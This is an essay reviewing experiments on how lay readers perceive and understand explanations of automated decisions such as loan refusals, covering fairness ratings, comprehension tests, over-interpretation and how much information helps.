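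In the answers to the five statements, ratings of whether the process was fair correlated more strongly with ratings of whether the result was deserved (0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) than with ratings of whether the reader understood the process (0.40). A reader who calls the process fair may therefore mean mainly that the applicant got what he deserved.

The study has other limits. The researchers wrote the explanations without a real model, so they could not test whether explanations accurately describe how a model decides. They acknowledge that explanations need to be more than comforting stories. The participants had nothing at stake and no way to appeal. The texts also differed in length and format, which may partly explain why the case-based ones scored badly.

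### The same styles from a real model

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) removed some of these limits by having a program generate all four styles for the same cases. Their model predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, based on race, age, type of charge and earlier convictions, including juvenile ones. For six cases each, 160 American crowdworkers rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made the prediction.

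Half of the participants saw explanations of a model that treated being African-American as a sign of higher risk. The other half saw explanations of a version trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to remove most of this effect. Each participant saw six cases, including two that the researchers picked because the biased model would have made the opposite prediction if the defendant's race had been different.

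This design makes the ratings more informative. A high average rating could simply mean that a text is reassuring, but if readers give lower ratings to the predictions that depended on race, the explanation has helped them find a real problem. Readers did rate these predictions as less fair, and the difference was larger with local explanations than with global ones. Counterfactuals were significantly better than feature influence at helping readers make this distinction (p = 0.02). That makes sense, since readers could see directly from a counterfactual that Nolan, whom the model expected to reoffend, would have got the opposite prediction if he had been white.

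However, a counterfactual sentence like this lowered the fairness rating only among readers who thought it unfair to use race. The roughly one-third of participants who considered it fair or were neutral did not rate the biased model as less fair than the adjusted one. Dodge and colleagues first looked for a special effect of counterfactuals on ratings of the biased model without considering participants' views on using race, and found none (p = 0.66). The effect became significant when they added those views to the analysis, so another study should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

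Counterfactuals can also fail to show that a model uses race. The researchers found only 23 defendants for whom a change of race alone would have changed the biased model's prediction, against 992 for whom it would not. They deliberately showed participants far more cases from the first group than would normally appear. In ordinary use, almost everyone would get a counterfactual that didn't mention race, even though the model used race for all of them. One participant who read such an explanation from the biased model thought the reason was "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair".

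Case-based explanations again seemed the least fair, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06 against feature influence and p = 0.08 against group statistics). Where possible, the program looked up everyone in the data with exactly the same entries and reported what percentage had the predicted outcome. For 16% of the test cases, most of these people had the opposite outcome. One reader objected that a defendant had been compared with only 22 people, of whom barely half reoffended. Unlike the story about Claire that Sarah receives, such an explanation shows how weak the evidence for a prediction is, so this time a low rating was a sensible response.

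### Any reason at all

Dodge and colleagues gave every group an explanation, and Binns and colleagues mainly compared explanation styles with each other. In a much larger experiment, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) compared giving an explanation with giving none. The 4,250 participants, who matched the German population in age, gender and education, read refusal letters from public authorities. The letters refused an asylum seeker a transfer to another centre, a mother a daycare place and a graduate a place on a master's programme. Half of the participants saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated, and the other half saw letters signed by an official.

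Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two. The table shows the increase in this average compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason | Daycare letter | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty phrase | We apply the relevant regulations | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity at the centres chosen | +0.48 | +0.34 |
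| Rule and cause | The rule, and: your chosen centres have no places | +1.22 | +0.82 |
| Rule and counterfactual | The rule, and: you could have had a place further away | +1.10 | +0.74 |

Specific reasons raised the ratings most, especially for automated decisions. People rated human decisions about half a point higher than automated ones when no specific reasons were given, but only about 0.2 points higher when they were. Causes and counterfactuals did about equally well overall. In the daycare case, though, the cause did significantly better, perhaps because the mother had asked for a place within walking distance and had little use for one further away.

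More worryingly, the empty phrase raised the ratings even though it gave people no information about the decision, since authorities have to follow the regulations anyway. When an official had refused the university place, the phrase raised ratings more than stating the rule did, and about as much as giving the specific reasons. Part of the benefit of an explanation therefore seems to come from giving any explanation at all, even an uninformative one.

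The effects also depend on the type of decision. The University of Tokyo's *Explainable AI for Government* describes two experiments with senior officers of Japanese companies, using the same four explanation styles as Binns and colleagues. Some styles made the refusal of a grant seem fairer, but none made selection for a tax inspection seem fairer. Participants read only a general description of the kind of explanation offered, so they may have been rating the promise of an explanation.

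Job seekers have more personal experience of such decisions. In *Let's Get You Hired*, a 2025 study, they rated the fairness of an AI system's feedback on hiring decisions 40% higher than the fairness of the conventional hiring they had been through. The study attributes this to feedback that was transparent and could be acted on. But the comparison favours the AI system, because it sets a helpful demonstration against memories of real rejections, some of which probably came with no feedback.

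### Why a text that seems fair can mislead

True information can also make an unfair model look fair. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model to predict that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They asked 83 people to judge eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's data and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

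The group with the most information agreed with the model in 83% of cases, compared with 70% in the other two groups, and trusted it more than the group with the least information did. The least-informed group rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 on a scale of 1 to 7, while the other two groups rated it at 4.8. In the least-informed group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's full rule. Ratings for gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. The experiment used full-page displays with charts, so a short letter might have a weaker effect.

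However, some of the misleading items would fit easily into a letter. Predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results rather than the model's predictions. Most Black men in the data had passed, so these profiles helped to hide that the model would have predicted a fail for all of them.

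*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes that people judge a system by their own idea of how it works, which may be wrong. This would explain the result, because someone who sees a profile full of grades will naturally assume the model used them. A short explanation from a bank could have the same effect if it listed all the data the bank holds without saying which data affected the decision.

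Fairness ratings can't easily reveal this, because they tend to follow a reader's general impression. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people's ratings of counterfactuals for fairness, trust, completeness, consistency and feasibility largely rose and fell together. The two fairness ratings that Henning and Langenbach collected, for the decision and for the procedure, correlated at 0.88.

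A company that chose its wording by fairness ratings would also have a reason to leave out the most important facts. Readers like counterfactuals they can act on, and those who object to the use of race give lower ratings when the text reveals it. Kenji's employer would therefore get better ratings by telling him about his lack of experience than by telling him that his race played a role, even though he needs to know about the role of race to contest the decision.

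A popular counterfactual may be unreliable even as advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose bank suggests raising her account balance to $14,000. She is likely to assume that a higher balance would also work and that the bank would give similar applicants similar advice, but with a complex model, both assumptions can be false.

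People may also be less likely to object to a decision that seems fair. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release on research, explaining how the AI reached its decision increased people's trust in unfavourable rulings and made them less inclined to appeal. This is welcome when the ruling is right, but it makes a wrong ruling less likely to be corrected.

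An explanation can make people more forgiving of an automated decision even when it describes the algorithm's bias. Dolan (2026), in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, reports on a study in which people were less outraged when an algorithm refused loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They became even more forgiving after reading how the algorithm had learned its bias from past data. The explanation only described where the discrimination came from, which gave them no reason to think the refusals were fairer. The participants were observers, and refused applicants might be less forgiving.

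The opposite can also happen. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants decided parole cases with the help of an AI system. Charts that revealed the system's unfairness led them to make fairer decisions but also lowered their ratings of the system's usability, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have removed the charts.

People's confidence is also an unreliable sign that an explanation has helped them. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 British adults. Those who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more able to challenge its mistakes, but overall they recognised fewer of the wrongful refusals.

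## Experiments on whether lay readers understand

Many researchers test readers' understanding of an explanation by asking how the model decides, because such questions usually have a right answer, unlike fairness ratings. But a reader can get one kind of question right and another kind wrong after reading the same sentence.

### Four ways to measure understanding

Suppose the bank with the points formula sends its applicant this letter:

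> We refused your application because your yearly income was €28,000. With an income of €34,000, you would have got the loan.

Researchers could test her understanding in four ways:

| Measure | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | A man earns €30,000, asks for €8,000, has missed no payments and has lived at his address for two years. Will he get the loan? | Yes |
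| Naming the deciding feature | Which of your entries counted most against you? | Income and the missed payment, equally |
| Saying what change would alter the result | What income would have got you the loan? | €34,000 |
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the decision, from 1 to 7? | None |

She can answer the question about income by repeating the letter. The same sentence will probably mislead her about the man, who earns less than €34,000 but scores 60 points and gets the loan. She will name income as the deciding feature, which is partly right. She may still give herself a 7 because every word of the letter was clear.

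People who want a different outcome most need to know what to change. To contest the decision, they also need to know what the explanation leaves out. Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, count recognising these gaps as part of comprehension, which they measure separately from readers' confidence in their answers and satisfaction with the explanation. In one of their sample questions, a bank rejects a loan "because of your income", and the reader must judge whether income was the strongest factor. The best answer seems to be "can't say", since the bank gives income as a reason without saying how much it mattered relative to other factors.

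Even tests with right answers differ in difficulty. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reviews two studies in which people were worse at answering questions about changes than at predicting a result from the features.

### Rules and examples

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared explanations that give a rule with ones that give examples. Participants used a simulated app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. Both kinds were contrastive, meaning they addressed why the app recommended one dose rather than another.

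Warren and colleagues report that the rules helped people identify the deciding feature more than the examples did. People who read rules also felt they understood the app better than people who got no explanation. But neither kind of explanation helped people predict what the app would recommend, and participants tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

These results are compatible because a rule names the deciding feature, so readers only have to remember it to identify it. To predict the next dose, they also need to know how the other features affect the dose, which a rule about one decision doesn't reveal. If researchers had asked only about the deciding feature, or only how well people felt they understood, the explanations would have seemed to work.

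### "If" against "because"

A bank can explain the same refusal by saying "you would have got the loan if you had asked for less" or "we refused the loan because you asked for a lot". Warren and colleagues compared these two kinds of wording in an experiment with 127 people and an imaginary app, SafeLimit, which predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses their weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had eaten.

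Participants guessed the result in 40 cases. After each guess they saw the right answer, in a form that depended on their group:

- **Counterfactual:** If John had drunk 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit.
- **Causal:** John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- **No explanation:** John is over the limit.

Participants then judged 40 new cases without seeing answers or explanations. Over both halves of the test, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the group without explanations 59.0%. Only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was statistically significant. That difference is about four more right answers in 80 cases, on a test where guessing would get about half right.

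The ratings differed more. On a satisfaction scale that runs up to 40, counterfactuals scored 27.8 and causal explanations 22.8. Bare results scored 25.9, not significantly different from either. Readers may have disliked the causal sentences because these only repeat an entry already on the screen, whereas the counterfactual adds that 3 units would have been few enough.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used the same app but left out the figures. Their explanations were either counterfactual ("she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units") or causal ("she was under the limit because she drank few units"). In the first of four experiments, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases. The participants judged the counterfactual explanations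 more helpful, but their predictions were equally accurate and they were equally confident with both types.

In the second experiment, 173 other people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive. Celar and Byrne counted a decision as accurate if it agreed with the app. This time the counterfactual group was more accurate overall, but only because of the cases under the limit. In the cases over the limit, people who had read "because" sentences were more accurate by about 8 percentage points.

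Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn most from the sentence that mentions the bad outcome. For someone under the limit, that sentence is the counterfactual ("would have been over"), and for someone over it, that sentence is the causal one. A refusal is a bad outcome, so this is some evidence for telling a loan applicant "we refused your loan because of a missed payment" as well as what would have got her the loan. The evidence isn't strong, because this pattern was not among the study's hypotheses and the 8-point difference could plausibly be as small as 1. Neither study tested the two wordings together, although Wachter and colleagues' original examples combine them.

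### Yes-or-no facts and familiar units

The topic of a sentence seems to matter more than whether it uses "if" or "because". In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people were most accurate when they had to consider gender, followed by whether the person had eaten, both of which have only two possible values. They were less accurate with units of alcohol, weight and drinking time. With practice they improved on the first two features but not on the other three.

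However, this happened in every group, including the one without explanations, so people probably learned from seeing the right answers. Warren and colleagues noticed that accuracy fell as the number of different values rose. Weight had 36 values in their cases and drinking time had 60, so the number of values may explain part of the difficulty.

They suggest that people may find advice to improve a credit score from "bad" to "good" easier to understand than advice to improve it from 3.4 to 4.6, but someone who wants to act on the advice has to know where "good" begins. "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" avoids this problem because it involves no threshold. When the explanation concerns income or the loan amount, the applicant needs the figure, even if it is harder to reason with.

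Familiar content helped more than either wording did. Celar and Byrne kept the numbers and logic of the alcohol cases but relabelled them as cases for an imaginary chemical-safety app. Units of alcohol became pH units, for instance, and the person's weight became an exposure limit in parts per million. With the new labels, accuracy in the first experiment fell from 66% to 56%.

The remaining two experiments show that much of the 66% came from what people already knew. Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less put people over the limit. If participants had learned from the explanations, they would have predicted the reversed decisions. But their predictions for the alcohol app matched its decisions only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. With chemicals they matched 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

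People also rated the reversed explanations as much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they could see that the alcohol explanations were wrong. Celar and Byrne mention finance as an area where people may have few beliefs of their own. An applicant would probably object if a bank told her that a higher income had counted against her, but she might not know whether it made sense for having three credit cards rather than two to count against her.

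The order of the facts can matter too. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested explanations of recommendations. Participants answered 86.5% of questions correctly when their own history determined how the explanation was organised, and between 64% and 73% with three other ways of organising it. Unlike a recommendation service, a bank that has just received an application usually doesn't know much about what the applicant cares about.

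### Conclusions the explanation does not support

The earlier experiments tested whether people learned something true. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) also tested whether participants noticed what an explanation did not tell them. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read about models that use measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone is at high risk of a chronic disease.

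About half of them saw explanations of a decision tree, and the others saw explanations of a logistic regression, which is a kind of weighted sum. Xuan and colleagues chose these readable models so that every explanation would be completely faithful, which meant that any misunderstanding came from how people read it. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each about a different person and disease:

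- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall.
- **Decision surface:** a chart of how one person's result would change if two of the measurements changed.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence stating, for example, that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29.
- **Model architecture:** the whole model, as a formula with a table or as a tree diagram.

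For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. The counterfactual came with a note that this was the smallest change that would alter the result, so readers could reject the statement that a BMI of 29 would have been enough by itself. The other statement was that glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven measurements. Readers could not know this from the counterfactual, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

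| Explanation | Right when the explanation settles the statement | Right when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the study's regression results. Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so with every explanation except the counterfactual, people did worse than chance at noticing that they couldn't know the answer. Those who did better on the statements that the explanations settled did no better on the others.

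Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they over-interpret most. The two charts fit this pattern, but four kinds of explanation are too few to establish a rule, and the statements were not equally hard. People could read the answer off the decision surface, whereas with the counterfactual they had to reason from the word "smallest". Prior knowledge may also have affected the answers. For example, the bar chart left open the statement that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, but someone who has read about diabetes might well call it true without misreading the chart.

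The confidence ratings are more worrying. When an explanation showed whether a statement was true or false, people who got it right were more confident than people who got it wrong. When the feature importance and model architecture explanations didn't show this, people who invented an answer were more confident than those who recognised that there wasn't one. For the other two explanations, the difference was not significant.

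Counterfactuals misled people least, but only about half of the participants could work out what the sentence implied. People also found them harder to understand than the charts, and less detailed than the other three explanations. This is a poor result for a method that its supporters recommend as simple, though the comparison is also between one sentence and charts.

An earlier study by Chromik and colleagues (2021) examined explanations like SHAP's. According to Xuan and colleagues, it found that people treated explanations of single decisions as descriptions of the whole model and overestimated how much they had understood. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. An applicant who reads that her missed payment lowered her score by 6 points might conclude that a missed payment lowers everyone's score by 6 points. The bank's formula subtracts 8 points for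 a missed payment, and her figure is smaller only because the average applicant has 0.25 missed payments.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to identify the goal a computer program was pursuing. When people were given the most technical of the explanations tested, their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

### How readers fill the gaps

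Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, investigated how these errors arise. They trained a model on real credit data and interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviewees learned that an applicant called Alex had asked for a higher credit limit and scored 31. They then saw three explanations of this score, one at a time: SHAP shares, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

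After each explanation, the interviewees answered four questions: which three features had the biggest impact, whether a given feature raised or lowered Alex's score, whether the score would rise or fall if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. None of the explanations answers all four, but the interviewees rarely said they couldn't tell. They assumed something about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that assumption.

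Four of the nine participants thought the SHAP shares showed how changing a feature would affect the score. One reasoned that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". This reasoning is right for the loan applicant's income but wrong for her loan amount, which also has a negative share.

When shown the counterfactual, seven of the nine participants assumed that the features in the smallest change needed for a different decision were the most important. A loan applicant told only that €6,000 more in income would have been enough for approval would likewise conclude that income had counted most, even though her missed payment lowered her score just as much.

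Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, even though the interviewees had everything they needed. They tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. They took another explanation as confirmation if it seemed to support their answer, and some ignored it if it didn't. A chatbot that answered their questions with the right explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told them what was wrong with their first interpretation.

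Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that people can ask about an explanation on the screen. If the explanation can't show what they ask for, the chatbot says why and supplies one that can. The team tested it online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP shares or the curves. One group got only the explanation and a brief note on what it conveys. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and a third had the full chatbot. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The table gives the proportion of unanswerable questions for which people correctly chose "cannot tell".

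| Help during practice | SHAP shares | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies the missing information | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With SHAP shares, accuracy on the answerable questions also rose with a chatbot, from 67.6% to about 80%, so people had learned to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, not just to choose "cannot tell" more often. However, the groups with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study, and some of the improvement may come from the extra practice.

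An unsupported conclusion can still be true, and the test doesn't count how often people's inventions would have harmed them. It does show that a note on what an explanation conveys is not enough to stop people reading more into it. A letter could instead address the likeliest mistake directly and supply the missing fact:

> You would have got the loan with an income of €34,000. This does not mean that income was the main reason for our decision, because your missed payment lowered your score just as much as your income did, compared with the average applicant.

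None of these experiments tested such a letter, and a few sentences may help readers less than asking a chatbot ten or more questions. Readers may also dislike the warning. With SHAP shares, people whose chatbot only pointed out the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. Adding the missing information removed this effect.

### Whether the gains carry over

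For the applicant, the new case is usually her own next application, with a different income or a smaller loan. The experiments suggest that she will learn little about it from explanations of earlier decisions. The counterfactual group in Warren and colleagues' study kept its small advantage after the explanations stopped, but its members had read 40 of them and seen the right answer each time, whereas a refused applicant gets one letter. The gains from the 2026 chatbot were much larger and also carried over to new applicants. But those participants had a new explanation for each applicant, so they had learned to read explanations rather than to predict the model without them.

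This favours telling the applicant about the particular change she is considering. If she wants to know whether €8,000 would be approved, a sentence answering that question means she does not have to generalise.

Online participants also differ from the people who receive refusals. Warren's and Celar's studies accepted only native English speakers. In the UK study of over-interpretation, 64% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and more educated participants understood more, so the general population would probably do worse. The studies usually excluded participants who missed attention checks, but a bank has to write for inattentive customers too. Celar and Byrne's second experiment excluded a third of its participants, and more than half of those excluded were removed for strong views about drinking and driving or handling chemicals.

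The participants also received a fixed payment and lost nothing if they misread a sentence. Someone who urgently needs a loan might study the letter more carefully than any of them, or might stop reading at the word "refused". The data also wasn't about the participants themselves. A real applicant knows whether she missed a payment in March, so she could notice an error that no online participant could have.

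## Experiments on how much information helps

Researchers who test explanations on lay readers often keep the texts short, and companies have a reason to do the same because the GDPR calls for "concise" information. Researchers often assume that brevity helps without testing it. For example, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) kept the explanations in *There Is Not Enough Information* short to avoid information overload, the point at which added information makes a reader understand or decide worse. They acknowledged that they had not examined overload.

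The usual argument for brevity comes from psychology. In 1956, George Miller argued that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, though a familiar item can be quite large. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. But someone reading a letter can look back at it, so Miller's limit does not set a maximum number of sentences.

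### Readers ask for more

In a 2021 pilot study, Schoeffer and colleagues showed 58 people an automated decision to refuse a home loan. Everyone read the eleven facts the model had used, such as the applicant's income of $3,069 a month and the requested loan of $71,000. One group read nothing else. A second group also read a ranking of the eleven factors by importance, and a third read the facts, the ranking and three counterfactuals. One counterfactual was that the applicant would have got the loan with a co-applicant who earned at least $800 a month.

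Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how clear and understandable the explanation was. The average was 3.17 for the facts alone, 3.87 with the ranking and 4.12 with the counterfactuals as well. The improvement from adding the ranking was statistically significant. The study reports no significant further improvement from the counterfactuals, but with about 20 people in each group it could easily have missed a real one.

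The 2022 study had 397 participants, including a fourth group who learned only that the company had refused the loan. This time participants rated how adequate the explanation was ("informational fairness" in the study) and how much they trusted the system. The last column gives the proportion who said they needed more information to judge whether the procedure was fair.

| What people read | Adequacy (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) | Wanted more information |
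|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Facts used | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Facts and ranking | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Facts, ranking and counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

The list of facts did not significantly improve the adequacy rating, but the ranking and the counterfactuals each did. In their comments, people who had only the facts wanted to know how much each one counted and whether it had helped or hurt the applicant, which may explain the difference. Trust rose more slowly, and no single addition raised it significantly, perhaps because the longer texts also revealed things that people disliked, such as the use of gender.

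Additional information also raised new questions. One participant found it odd that the loan's length ranked so low when changing it would have got the applicant the loan. Both statements were true, because the ranking described the model overall and the counterfactual described one application, but the text didn't explain this.

A more serious problem is that people may feel better informed without understanding the decision. In the example Schoeffer and colleagues published from the pilot, credit history ranked first, but the applicant's credit history was good. A reader could easily conclude that it had counted against him and still rate the explanation as clear.

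In the larger study, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly also found the explanations more adequate. In the statistical model, the coefficient was 0.59 for self-rated AI knowledge and 0.37 for the amount of information. Knowledgeable people may get more out of the same text, or people who are confident about AI may simply give higher ratings. Schoeffer and colleagues estimated the two effects separately, so their results do not show whether a longer text helps a novice as much as it helps someone who knows about AI. The participants were unusually young, with an average age of 25.7, and nearly half were students.

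### What an extra idea costs

Lage and colleagues measured performance instead of asking for ratings. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, which nobody had prior knowledge of. Each explanation was a set of rules, such as "a calm alien wants dairy products or vegetables". Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether a change in circumstances would make a difference.

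The experiments varied how long the rules were, how many new concepts they introduced and how often the same conditions came up. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the reader had to work out before applying a rule. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer.

| What increased | Range tested | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | 2 to 10 | About 1 second per line |
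| Items in each line's result | 2 or 5 | About 2 seconds per item |
| New concepts | 1 to 5 | About 6 seconds per concept |
| Appearances of the same condition | 2 to 5 | No significant effect |

One new concept therefore added as much time as five or six extra lines. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people had to use every concept to find the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. The same is often true of a refusal letter, where an applicant can skip a sentence about somebody else's situation but not the term "risk band" if the letter gives it as the reason for her refusal.

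Naming a concept didn't help either. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a term and reused it than when the idea was spelled out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may make the text harder to scan.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only 367 of the 900 participants, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Those who remained could already do the task, so a harder text made them slower. People who had failed the practice questions might have made more mistakes or given up.

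For the bank in the earlier examples, this suggests that the shortest letter may not be the easiest one. It could write:

> Adverse bureau data and low residential stability put your applicant score below our cut-off.

Or it could write:

> We refused the loan partly because you missed a payment and have lived at your address for only two years. We add or subtract points for each item in your application. You had 44 points and needed 50.

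The second letter is more than twice as long, but an applicant can understand it without working out what "bureau data" and "residential stability" mean. It also gives her the pass mark, which some participants in the 2022 loan study still missed after reading the longest explanation.

### When a visible model hides its errors

An applicant may need to notice an error in her file. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a similar skill in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

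In the first experiment, some people had a model that used only bathrooms and floor area, and others had a model that used all eight facts. Half of each group could see the model's formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that both models gave nearly the same predictions. Any difference among these four groups therefore came from how the model looked. A fifth group had no model.

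People who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's price.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a serious error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, had the same result.

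In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought that estimating first might have made people look at the apartment more carefully. To test this, they told half the participants in a fourth experiment that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The visible formula again made people worse at correcting the price if they hadn't been told this, but made no significant difference if they had.

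The researchers attribute these results to information overload, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. Anyone can keep two amounts in mind, one per bathroom and one per square foot. It seems more likely that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. Or the formula may have made the high price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each account for more than a million dollars. The message would have helped in either case, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

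There is some evidence that seeing more features made people perform worse. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the model's serious errors.

A bank could apply the successful remedies quite easily. It could ask the applicant to confirm her data before it explains the decision, as Huang and Grote propose, which resembles having people estimate the price first. It could also point to the entry that most needs checking:

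> Our records show a missed card payment in March. Please tell us if this is wrong.

The applicant knows whether she made the payment, but she may not think about it if the letter mentions only her income.

### Why the results differ

These experiments measured different things, so their seemingly conflicting results on whether more information helps can both hold for the same text. The loan studies asked people whether they felt informed, and the apartment experiments tested whether people could correct an error. In the experiment by Correll and colleagues, the group with the most information trusted a discriminatory model more than the group with the least. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of a system that advises doctors. In that study, overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much, while short or missing explanations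 reduced both trust and over-reliance.

Even trust does not always rise with the amount of information. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, Kizilcec concluded in 2016 that both too much and too little transparency can have undesirable effects on trust. They also mention that Langer and colleagues, who studied automated job interviews, suggested withholding some information from applicants to avoid negative reactions. A company could call an explanation shortened in this way concise, but the brevity would mainly benefit the company.

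The studies also differed in the type of information they gave. In the loan studies, the ranking and the counterfactuals answered questions that readers of shorter texts had asked, and used familiar words such as income, marriage and loan amount. The longest text contained eleven facts, a ranking of all eleven and three possible changes, but hardly any new concepts. By contrast, the apartment formula did not show participants that three bathrooms were odd for one bedroom. The alien experiments introduced new concepts to make the task harder.

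Leaving out too much can also be harmful. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the soundness and completeness of the explanations that a recommendation system gave its users. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything the system does. More complete explanations helped people understand more accurately how the system worked, and made them more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort of reading. Soundness mattered less, though oversimplified explanations caused problems.

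The study was small and qualitative, and its participants were learning how a system works. Someone who keeps using a recommendation system has more reason to learn its rules than someone who receives a single refusal. A bank also can't trade soundness for completeness, because the CJEU requires it to explain the procedure "actually applied". But the study's results count against cutting an explanation from four reasons to two merely because two are easier to read.

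### Short texts with more behind them

A bank might avoid the choice between short and complete by sending a short text that lets the reader ask for more. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021) argue in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* that for complex decisions no single fixed text can satisfy every reader. A short text leaves out information some people need, while a complete one makes each reader search through mostly irrelevant material. They propose letting readers choose their own path through the information.

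Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, tested a version of this idea with a demonstration loan system built by IBM. In the scenario, a bank refuses a customer, John, a loan, and a short text lists the changes that would improve his chances. In the layered version, readers could click on terms such as "credit inquiry" to open summaries that answered basic questions like why and how, and these summaries contained more clickable terms. Of the 97 people whose answers counted, 49 had the layered version and 48 had only the short text but could search the web.

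The layered group did better on a seven-question quiz (p = 0.036). A randomly chosen person from that group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The layers did not make people more satisfied, and people who had them found the information significantly more cumbersome. The typical reader in the layered group also spent about two minutes longer on the quiz, but this difference was not statistically significant.

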